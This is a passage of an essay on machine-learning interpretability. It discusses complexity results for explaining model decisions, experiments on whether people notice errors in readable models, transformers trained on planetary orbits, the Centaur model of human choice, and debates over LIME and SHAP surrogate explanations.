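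Extra inputs make a linear model harder to grasp, but a small tree can remain readable even with hundreds, because people can ignore any input the tree doesn't use. A tree with no size limit, however, can fit any finite set of data perfectly, and by then it is too large for anyone to understand. If every path through a tree has 20 yes-or-no questions, the tree has 1,048,576 endings. A patient person could still use the tree to check and explain any one prediction by answering 20 questions, but would have no idea how it behaves overall.

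Generalised additive models fall between these extremes. They replace the fixed weights of a linear model with curves, so an extra square metre could have a large effect for small flats and a slight one for big flats. The model still adds up the inputs' contributions, so people can plot and study each curve without considering the other inputs. Räz concludes that interpretability comes in degrees and varies along several dimensions, so one model can be easier to follow than another in some respects and harder in others.

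### How much work a computer needs

If readability depended only on human habits, a reader without those habits, such as Hooker and Hooker's imaginary Martian, should find no kind of model easier to read than another. One can test this by comparing how much computation it takes to answer questions about different kinds of model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this for questions about single decisions.

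One of their problems is to find a minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other facts are. Formally, let M be a model that takes n yes-or-no facts about a case and answers yes or no. Given a case x and a number k, the problem is to decide whether there is a set S of at most k facts such that M(z) = M(x) for every case z that agrees with x on all the facts in S.

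The rearrest list uses ages and numbers instead of yes-or-no facts, but the same idea applies. For a man of 40 with five prior offences, the offences alone are enough to determine the prediction, because the list predicts an arrest for everyone with more than three. For a woman of 40 with no prior offences, no single fact is enough. Her clean record is enough when combined with either her age or her sex, so one decision can have several equally short explanations.

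For a linear model, a computer can find the shortest one quickly. Suppose a bank approves a loan when

6a + 4b + 2c + d ≥ 6,

where each letter is 1 if the applicant meets some condition and 0 otherwise. An applicant who meets b, c and d scores 7. The computer ranks the facts by how much they help this applicant and works down the ranking until the decision is safe. Condition b guarantees only 4 points, but b and c guarantee 6, so those two suffice. Ranking is quick even with thousands of facts.

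No such shortcut works for neural networks in general. With 50 facts there are more than a thousand trillion possible sets, and checking just one set of ten facts could mean trying every combination of the other 40, about 1.1 trillion cases. Better methods exist for many networks, but computer scientists believe that with any method, the work in the worst case still grows extremely fast as the number of facts increases.

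*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the comparison to questions about a model's behaviour in every case. In the table, "quick" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no quick method exists unless some widely held assumptions of computer science, such as P ≠ NP, are false. The technical classes are in brackets.

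| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts suffice for this decision? | Quick | Quick | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that suffices for this decision? | Hard (NP-complete) | Quick | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How few facts must change to reverse this decision? | Quick | Quick | Hard (NP-complete) |
| How many of the cases that share these facts get a yes? | Quick | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |
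| What is the smallest set of facts that suffices for every decision? | Quick | Hard (coNP-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

A linear model displays all its weights, but they do not show directly which facts ever matter, which explains the last row. In the loan formula, d has a weight of 1 but never affects a decision. It could do so only if the other conditions added up to exactly 5, and they always add up to an even number. This is easy to see with three other weights, but with 60 large, irregular ones, it requires finding out whether some selection of them adds up to a particular total, which is a famous hard problem. Bassan and colleagues show that a linear model has no advantage over a neural network on this question, though a decision tree does.

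These results suggest that the advantage of simple models is more than a matter of human taste. Neural networks are at least as hard as the other two in every row, and strictly harder than both in the first three. The proofs don't depend on human psychology, so the Martian's computer would face the same difficulties.

However, the results do not rank models by how well a person can understand them. They compare whole classes of model in the worst case, and a particular small network may be easy to analyse. Conversely, a computer can quickly check whether a given set of facts suffices in a tree with a million endings, but no person could take in a tree that size. Barceló and colleagues say they do not offer their measure as the right definition of interpretability. Trees also do better than linear models on some questions in the table and worse on others, so the table does not show that simplicity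 is a single property.

Additive models show that a simple overall form is not enough either. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved that a computer can quickly find a minimum sufficient reason in such a model if each input has only a few possible values, because it can try them all. If the inputs are continuous, the task remains quick when the curves are splines, which are made of short polynomial pieces, but becomes hard when a neural network computes each curve. Both kinds of model are sums of separate curves, and someone who saw only the plots might not notice a difference.

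### Whether people notice more when they can see the formula

Rudin argues that readable models make mistakes easier to find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. They published their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York using a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its weights as well as its predictions or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

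In the first experiment, each person guessed what the model would predict for the prices of 12 flats, then saw its predictions and gave their own estimates. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

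The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. A linear model adds the same amount for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are, which makes it easy to follow but can also make it misprice unusual flats. People who saw the weights had the information they needed to notice this, yet they corrected the model less than people who saw a black box.

The researchers suspected that the display gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a message that pointed out the unusual flats, and seeing the weights was then almost no disadvantage. A later analysis of the first two experiments is consistent with this explanation,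 since people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

Defenders of simple models can reply that the black box in these experiments was the same linear formula with its weights hidden, so the experiments tested whether it helps to show people a simple model's workings, not whether simple models are better than complex ones. The participants were also members of the public who spent a short time on a task, unlike the engineers who worked on New York's grid. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that people who can follow a model will use it well. People can inspect a readable model for faults, but they still need to know where to look.

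### Images and language

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for what she calls structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior offences. A single pixel of a photograph means nothing on its own, so a short rule about one pixel would be easy to follow but useless. Words mean more, but each word's contribution to a text depends heavily on the words around it, so it is hard to add up separate contributions.

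In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) examines the problem in medicine, where the best-known successes of AI involve images. He distinguishes two kinds of interpretability by design. The strong kind uses a simple model, such as a regression or a small decision tree, while the moderate kind adds readable parts to a deep network. He thinks a simple model is unlikely to be an equal substitute for a deep network that diagnoses diseases from images very accurately.

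Knowing what a diagnostic network relies on would help doctors predict where it will fail. Some philosophers would do without this understanding and accept a network if trials show that it works, as doctors already do with drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Grote objects that trial results carry over to new hospitals less reliably for a network than for a drug. During its development, one network outperformed specialists at detecting a diabetic eye disease, but it could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Other researchers found that networks trained to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays often relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

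Grote therefore prefers the moderate kind of interpretability, even if it makes a model somewhat less accurate. BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, are one example. A BagNet scores small patches of an image separately and combines the scores in a linear model, so people can see how much each patch contributed. Grote reports that BagNets were nearly as accurate on a standard set of photographs as the best networks of the time.

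Rudin's example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, which she calls prototypes. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head resembles one prototype and its throat another. The network measures these similarities, weights them and adds them up, and the total determines its answer. Rudin says such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from, though harder to train.

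Alina Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, applied the idea to breast scans in 2021. Radiologists marked the edges of growths on some of the training images, and the researchers penalised the network for relying on irrelevant parts of the image. They measured how well its scores separated malignant growths from benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Radiologists scored 0.91 and the network scored about 0.07 lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unrestricted network would have done, so these figures do not show how much the readable design reduced accuracy.

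It is also debatable how much of a prototype network people can read. The last step is a weighted sum, which is as clear as any linear model. But the similarities in that sum come from many earlier layers, and a person who sees that the network matched two throats cannot tell whether it matched them by colour, texture or lighting. Grote asks whether it makes any difference to build such a display into the last layers of a network instead of adding it afterwards. It makes some difference, because the network calculates its answer from the similarities, so the display cannot be wrong about that step. But the earlier layers that produce the similarity scores are still a black box.

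Researchers have put more effort into explaining ordinary networks than into building readable ones. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which launched a programme in 2016 to fund methods for explaining black boxes after training. They write that readable designs became "somewhat of an afterthought".

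## Whether accurate prediction amounts to understanding the world

If explaining is only good imitation, a neural network that predicts something almost perfectly should already contain an explanation of it. Planetary orbits are a good test because physicists know the explanation, and also know that a model made of circles on circles can fit the same motions without explaining them.

### A network trained on orbits

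In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of a star and its planets at regular intervals, the network learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

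Newton's theory also gives the force on a planet at every moment. To test whether the network had learned anything similar, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task, predicting that force from the same positions. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's planets. A network that already computed something like the force should need only a few examples to learn to output it, but this network's predictions for the remaining points were poor.

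They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. To find the law behind its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². They ran the search on five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
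| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a simple method that copies the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples. The formulas in the table are therefore good evidence that no single law lay behind the network's predictions. They don't show that the network had adopted the laws they express, because the search returns the best formula it can find even when the numbers follow no simple law.

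Missing information about the masses does not fully explain the network's errors. A planet's own mass cancels out of its motion, as it did in the derivation of Kepler's law, so it can't be inferred from the positions. But in the test with arrows, Vafa and colleagues removed the masses from the problem by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. A correct answer then required only arrows that pointed at the sun and shrank with the square of the distance, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and the search still returned the wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

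A more serious objection to the training data is that the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, because it is small, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. Le Verrier found Neptune from the kind of disturbance that these data lack. Kepler's laws completely describe the simulated orbits, so the network could fit its training data without learning anything more. This makes its failure less surprising, but it doesn't support the mimicry thesis, which implies that such a good imitation should have been enough.

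The same study's experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a model can predict accurately without understanding. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the move each rated most likely was legal at least 99% of the time. When they trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet its mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The initial training had rewarded only the distinctions that affect which moves are legal next.

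Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. The models' guesses of the force at the other positions were mostly poor, although all three could have recited Newton's law. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so this small test is weak evidence of what language models can do now.

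### Newton's force or Kepler's ellipse

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the numbers the network attached to each label, the best fit had an R² of 0.86. A network that cannot tell positions apart accurately cannot work out the distances on which the inverse square law depends.

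Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training positions, so that it learned to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use. Over a short time Δt, Newton's theory gives the next position as

r₊ ≈ 2r − r₋ − GM(Δt)² r/|r|³,

where r is the planet's current position measured from the sun and r₋ is the previous one. The part 2r − r₋ is where the planet would arrive if it simply repeated its last step, and the final term is the effect of gravity. Two positions are therefore enough, and a network that receives only two can hardly avoid computing something like the force. A network that receives 100 has another option, which is to work out what ellipse they lie on and continue it.

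To see which method the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues looked for weighted sums of the numbers inside them that reproduced the force or the ellipse's dimensions. The table gives the approximate R² of the best fits.

| Quantity | Network given 2 positions | Network given 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two networks given the same task learned different models, one closer to Newton's and one closer to Kepler's. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. This is awkward for the mimicry thesis, since the better imitation was further from the explanation physicists accept.

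An intervention should distinguish the two. Suppose a collision slows a planet on a circular orbit by 30%. The planet falls to about a third of its former distance from the star before it swings out again. One step after the collision, the two latest positions reflect the new speed, so a network that applied the formula above would predict the fall. A network that fits an ellipse would still be using 99 positions from the old circle. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models will do better in unfamiliar situations.

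Being able to read the force from inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. To show that it does, someone would have to change the network's internal value for the force and check that the predicted path bends to match. The researchers also relied on Newtonian mechanics when they chose to supply two positions and when they decided to look for a force.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues kept the 7,000 bins and added physical guidance instead. They trained one version to also report angular momentum, which stays constant on an undisturbed orbit. Its average squared forecasting error was 0.14, compared with 1.08 for the unguided network, whose errors varied a lot between training runs. The version that learned forces best used positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet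 moved. After further training on 25 true forces per orbit, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the unguided network. A perfect score is 1, and 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. A third version made the most accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions, so the best forecaster was again not the best at learning forces.

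Studies of other physical systems give mixed results. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) examines motions generated by a diffusion model, a network that works by removing noise step by step. The energy of an isolated system should stay constant, but the paper reports that it varied at least 7,500 times more in these motions than in the correct ones. By contrast, *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to predict motion and had internal quantities that stayed approximately constant along each path when the energy was similar to that in the training data. So training for prediction sometimes leads to quantities that physicists recognise.

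A system can also succeed at a task with a poor model of the world, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They studied programs that learn to control simple machines, such as a motor that swings a pendulum upright. Some programs scored well although their internal models were inaccurate after only a few steps. They then removed the parts of one program that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned its movements from the internal model alone. The versions that had learned to control a pendulum or balance a pole from images did much worse. The removed parts had been making up for a bad model, and this could not be seen from the scores.

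In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a middle position, on which a system understands something about its target if it contains a model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks that many networks meet this standard but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of many fragments that each work locally instead of a few general principles. That is a fair description of Vafa and colleagues' network. But Freeborn deliberately sets a low standard and doesn't claim that meeting it is enough for causal explanation.

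### Predicting what people will choose

Psychologists have no equivalent of Newton's law to check a model of human choice against. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature*) presents a model, also called Centaur, that predicts what a participant in a psychology experiment will choose next. The researchers built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on Psych-101, a collection of written records of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in experiments that the researchers had altered, for instance by giving the same task a different cover story.

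Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that it is a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. Centaur could probably be trained to fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that no mind produced. This objection resembles the complaint that epicycles can trace a letter W. It is weaker against the trained model than against the training method, because the trained model makes definite predictions that can turn out wrong.

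*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that if a test compares only outputs, a system that thinks and one that doesn't could earn the same score. It accuses Centaur's makers of assuming functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, without defending it. But even a functionalist should want more evidence than matching outputs. A state's role includes how it leads to other states, and this can differ even when every output is the same, as it did in the two sorting programs.

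Centaur's outputs also sometimes differ from people's. When the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, while most people recall about seven. A theory of memory would have to include the cause of that limit, but a model trained to predict choices needs to include it only where the limit affects the choices in its data.

Changing an experiment's cover story is a kind of intervention, so Centaur's success there is stronger evidence than its success on the original version. But this changes only what the participant reads, so it doesn't show whether anything inside Centaur corresponds to a state of a person's mind and would respond the same way if someone could change both.

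Binz and colleagues also showed how Centaur could help psychologists find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products using expert ratings. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not. Centaur's success on these choices showed that the rule had missed something predictable, and the researchers used them to improve the rule until it fitted the data about as well as Centaur. A psychologist can read the improved rule and test it as a claim about how people decide.

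### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists once got prediction and understanding from the same simple models. A standard example is a method that Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published in 1986 for working out the direction of an arm movement from motor cortex activity. The method assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires faster the closer the movement is to it. It adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by its neuron's firing rate. Suppose four neurons prefer north, east, south and west, and fire 17, 17, 3 and 3 times a second. North exceeds south by 14 and east exceeds west by 14, so the estimated direction is north-east.

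Anyone who has followed this can see that faster firing by the east neuron would turn the estimate towards the east. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, uses this ability as the test of whether a model is intelligible. The test follows the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Neural networks now predict movements from brain activity much more accurately, but they fail this test, and writing out their equations would not help because they would contain far too many terms. Chirimuuta concludes that, for models of what neurons compute, predictive accuracy trades off against understanding.

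The older models rest on assumptions neuroscientists know to be false. Chirimuuta therefore thinks a non-factive account, on which understanding doesn't require truth, makes better sense of the trade-off. If understanding meant knowing facts about the brain, it would be odd for the less accurate model to provide more of it.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that there is a trade-off between prediction and understanding. They accept that the most accurate models may be the hardest to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and how easy a model is to understand is a poor guide to how much they can learn about the brain from it. Crook and Kästner also separate two obstacles that often occur together. Training a network does not explain how it works, and the explanation, once found, may be complicated. Careful analysis after training could overcome the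 first obstacle, and scientists can combine the results with what they learn by other methods.

Crook and Kästner are right that Chirimuuta's argument treats the two kinds of understanding as one. But on their own view, understanding the brain includes being able to make rough predictions about it without exact calculation. Someone who studies a complicated network must still end up with an account simple enough to allow such predictions. Whether there is a trade-off in practice therefore depends on how often people can extract such an account from a network, and nobody can settle that by arguing about what "understanding" means.

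In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay for The Transmitter, Zador (2026) attributes the gap between prediction and understanding to a lack of compression. For Zador, a good theory describes a great many observations briefly enough for people to run it in their heads. AI systems have room for far more, so their models don't have to be short. Zador adds that most people may not mind the lack of understanding. The main American science agencies receive about 250 times as much money as the national arts agency, and Zador doubts that this is because the public finds understanding beautiful. Zador thinks the public will probably be satisfied if predictions alone lead to drugs and treatments for seizures.

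Zador still wants understanding because it carries over to new problems. The network trained on orbits could predict the movements of points of light, but its makers could never have used it to send a rocket to the moon. Compression alone doesn't explain this difference. Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network found an ellipse, which compresses thousands of positions into a few numbers, but an ellipse doesn't help predict what happens when a rocket fires its engine. Newton's law is useful there because it still holds when something disturbs the orbit.

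*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, gives a similar definition, linking causal explanation to *invariant* prediction. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might learn to use headaches to predict whether a patient's symptoms will improve. That prediction fails if patients take a painkiller, which removes the headaches but not the improvement. A prediction based on dopamine still holds. On this view, a successful explanation is still a kind of prediction, as the mimicry thesis holds, but scientists have to manipulate a system's parts to learn which predictions keep holding. Rankings such as Brain-Score, which compares models by how well they predict brain recordings, are not enough on their own.

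### Evidence that connects a model to its target

Emily Sullivan argues that people who worry about black boxes have the wrong concern. Her main example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first ran with coins on a checkerboard. The two kinds of coin represent people of different races, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays where it is even if five of them are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board still becomes segregated.

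Schelling's model showed how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they had done so in any real city. Sociologists found limited evidence of that only years later. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, concludes that the model could not explain actual segregation until then, although it had been fully transparent from the start. She attributes this to "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence that the causes or dependencies in a model also operate in the world. People also do not need to know every detail of how a model runs. They can learn from Schelling's result without following each coin or knowing what programming language a computer version uses.

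In her view, link uncertainty is also the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network, such as the one that classifies moles. But opacity makes link uncertainty harder to reduce. Sociologists could read Schelling's model, so they knew that to test it they had to ask people about their preferences. Doctors who do not know whether a network relies on the colour of a mole or on a pen mark beside it do not know which connection to investigate. Physicists had plenty of evidence about gravity, but they still had to run special tests to discover that the orbit network's predictions did not depend on gravity in the right way.

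Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, tries to reconcile the optimists and the sceptics by asking what a person needs to understand why something happened. The person must have an explanation that is correct at least in its main points, accept it with good reason, and be able to draw conclusions from it. Beisbart considers networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, though their makers used hardly any meteorology. Someone who learns from such a network that there will be a storm doesn't thereby understand why. For that, the network would have to contain an explanation, and scientists usually don't know whether it does, so they can't accept the explanation, use it or justify it.

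Beisbart accepts that scientists can still infer useful information from a network as part of a wider investigation, much as Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve their rule. This seems to describe the successful cases better than saying that networks provide understanding or that they provide none. It also applies to Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network, which may well contain an explanation of the orbits, although a person who saw only its forecasts would learn nothing about gravity. Liu and colleagues could recognise the force inside the network because Newton had already described it, but meteorologists or neuroscientists looking for an unknown law in a network would not know in advance what to look for.

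## Whether a simplified stand-in can explain a neural network

When a bank's neural network refuses someone a loan and the applicant asks why, the network itself needs explaining. The bank has every number in it, but nothing short enough to tell the applicant. Researchers often fill this gap with a surrogate model, a small program that imitates the network, and offer it as the explanation. This puts the mimicry thesis into practice and tests it unusually fairly, because anyone who doubts the imitation can run the network on the same case and compare the answers.

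### How LIME and SHAP work

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It explains one output at a time. Suppose a network takes in a single number x and returns x², but nobody knows this, and someone asks why it returned 9 when x was 3. LIME works in four steps:

1. It makes altered copies of the case, such as 2.8, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.2.
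2. It runs the network on each copy, which gives 7.84, 8.41, 9.61 and 10.24.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original case.
4. It fits a straight line to the weighted results.

The line is very close to 6x − 9, and its slope is the explanation. It means that a small increase in x near 3 raises the output by about six times that amount.

| x | Network's output | Line fitted near 3 (6x − 9) | Line fitted from −3 to 3 |
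|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.60 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | −9 | 3 |
| −3 | 9 | −27 | 3 |

The local line is off by (x − 3)², which is 0.01 at x = 3.1 and 36 at x = −3. Fitting one line to the whole range from −3 to 3 does not help. The best line is flat because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, and anyone who took it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that x, the only input, has no effect.

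Real networks have many inputs, and LIME gives each one a weight. For a photograph, the inputs can be patches of the image, which LIME switches off by greying them out. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the snow. Ten of 27 students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. So an imitation that is wrong for most inputs can still help people discover something true about the classifier it imitates.

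SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a network estimates the risk of default at 20% for the average applicant and 50% for an applicant with a low income and large debts. To measure the effect of income alone, SHAP keeps this applicant's income, fills in other people's debts and averages the network's outputs.

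| What SHAP keeps from the applicant | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Low income | 30% |
| Large debts | 24% |
| Both | 50% |

The low income adds 10 points if SHAP includes it first and 26 if SHAP includes it after the debts. SHAP averages the two and gives income a share of 18 points. The debts add 4 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their share is 12. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order, or estimates that average when there are too many orders to try.

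The shares always add up to the gap between the applicant and the average, here 30 points. But 16 of those points come from the combination of low income and large debts, and SHAP splits them equally between the two. An applicant who sees a share of 12 for debts might expect to gain 12 points by reducing them to a typical level, but the table suggests a gain of 20.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations from a simplified surrogate must be wrong, and she recommends readable models partly because they need no separate explanation that could misdescribe them. If a surrogate always agreed with the network, people could use it instead of the network. If it sometimes disagrees, some of its explanations are false. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and people can't tell which of its explanations are false. They also have two models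 to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

Rudin makes a related complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affect a network's output. In her example, two maps of the same photograph, one meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph matter but not how the network uses them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

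The first half of the dilemma isn't really an objection to explaining networks. If researchers found a short program that always agreed with a network, they would know which output the network gives for every input, and being able to replace the network would be an added benefit. The second half depends on whether people know where the surrogate fails. The line 6x − 9 is wrong almost everywhere, but it does no harm to someone who uses it only near 3. An overall agreement rate of 90% doesn't show where the surrogate fails.

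### Surrogates as idealised models

The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that a surrogate computes something different from the network and sometimes gives a different output. He argues that it can still help people understand the network, because the idealised models of science have the same two faults. His main comparison is with the ideal gas law, but the pendulum is an even closer match. When physicists replace sin θ with θ, they use a straight line that fits a curve near one point, as LIME does.

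Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods help people in the same ways as a physicist's. They make the model simple enough to follow, and they show what makes no difference. When LIME greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, people can see that the background did not matter. The falsehoods also direct attention to the patterns people care about. A loan applicant wants to know which modest changes would alter the decision, so LIME can reasonably ignore what would happen if the applicant's income rose a hundredfold.

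Such a flag can be false, as when the flat line in the table flags x as irrelevant. Physicists can work out when the forces between gas particles are too small to matter, but someone who receives a LIME explanation usually has no such calculation for the network. They could test the flag by making larger changes to the inputs and running the network again, though LIME doesn't do this for them. Fleisher argues only that nothing rules out successful uses of these methods in principle, and he seems to be right. He doesn't claim that current methods pass this kind of test, and he grants that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which inputs mattered and that successful uses may be rare.

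Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare surrogates to scientific models, but they find the comparison less reassuring. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering, and engineers know that it fails at very high precision or very small scales. To trust an approximation, people need to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where nobody has checked. Experts debugging a network may know this, but a loan applicant almost certainly does not, so an approximation that is useful to the bank's engineers can mislead the applicant.

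An example from the computer scientist Tim Miller shows the limits of a linear model. Someone hears that a creature has six legs and four wings, and concludes that it is a bee. If it turns out to have three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly. It is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings. A linear model has to give legs one weight and wings another, and no pair of weights captures this reasoning.

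The results also depend on what the method substitutes for the real inputs. If it replaces patches of a photograph with grey, patches that were already grey seem to have no effect. If it blurs them instead, only fine texture seems to matter, and colour seems to have no effect. LIME and SHAP also weight the altered copies differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues say there is no reason in advance to prefer any of these choices.

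They recommend explanations that don't use a stand-in, such as "the network would have approved the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". A computer can search for the case most similar to the applicant's that gets the desired answer and check it by running the network. In the earlier example, someone who wanted an output of 16 instead of 9 would learn that x has to be exactly 4. Using the line 6x − 9 instead gives about 4.17, where the network's real output is 17.4.

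This avoids Rudin's dilemma, because the statement about income is completely true but couldn't replace the network. But it covers only one alternative case, so it doesn't tell the applicant whether a smaller debt would also have worked. Someone also has to decide whether 5,000 more in income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the explanation can use it to discourage people from contesting a decision.

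### Understanding without a true explanation

Fleisher defends surrogates as a source of explanations. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez defends them more radically and proposes that people stop asking for explanations in the traditional sense, which have to be true. Páez thinks nobody can give a true explanation of a particular output of a deep network, even with access to its training data and all its weights. Páez proposes that people aim for understanding instead and, like Catherine Elgin, thinks they can get it from literally false models. How much understanding is enough depends on who needs it. A doctor who uses a diagnostic network doesn't have to understand it as well as an engineer does.

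In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez finds important differences between surrogates and the toy models of science, such as Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. A physicist who models a skater on frictionless ice can put the friction back later, but if someone kept putting detail back into a surrogate, it would turn into the network it was supposed to explain. A surrogate also can't be the kind of model Strevens favors, which keeps only the true causes. Many different surrogates imitate a network about equally well, and Páez thinks no truth could show which one picks out the right inputs.

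That last step is doubtful, because researchers can test which inputs the network responds to. If one surrogate relies on income and another on postcode, they can change the postcode, keep the income the same and see whether the network's output changes.

For Páez, a surrogate is good if it helps people use the original model and predict how it would respond to changes. One of the main examples is a small decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest that rates patients' risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but they also tested how well people could use it. They asked people to work out how a change in a patient's record would alter the rating and to identify high-risk groups. People answered more of the questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Such tests are uncommon. Páez cites a survey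 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations (such as "if your income had been higher"), only 36 of which included a user study.

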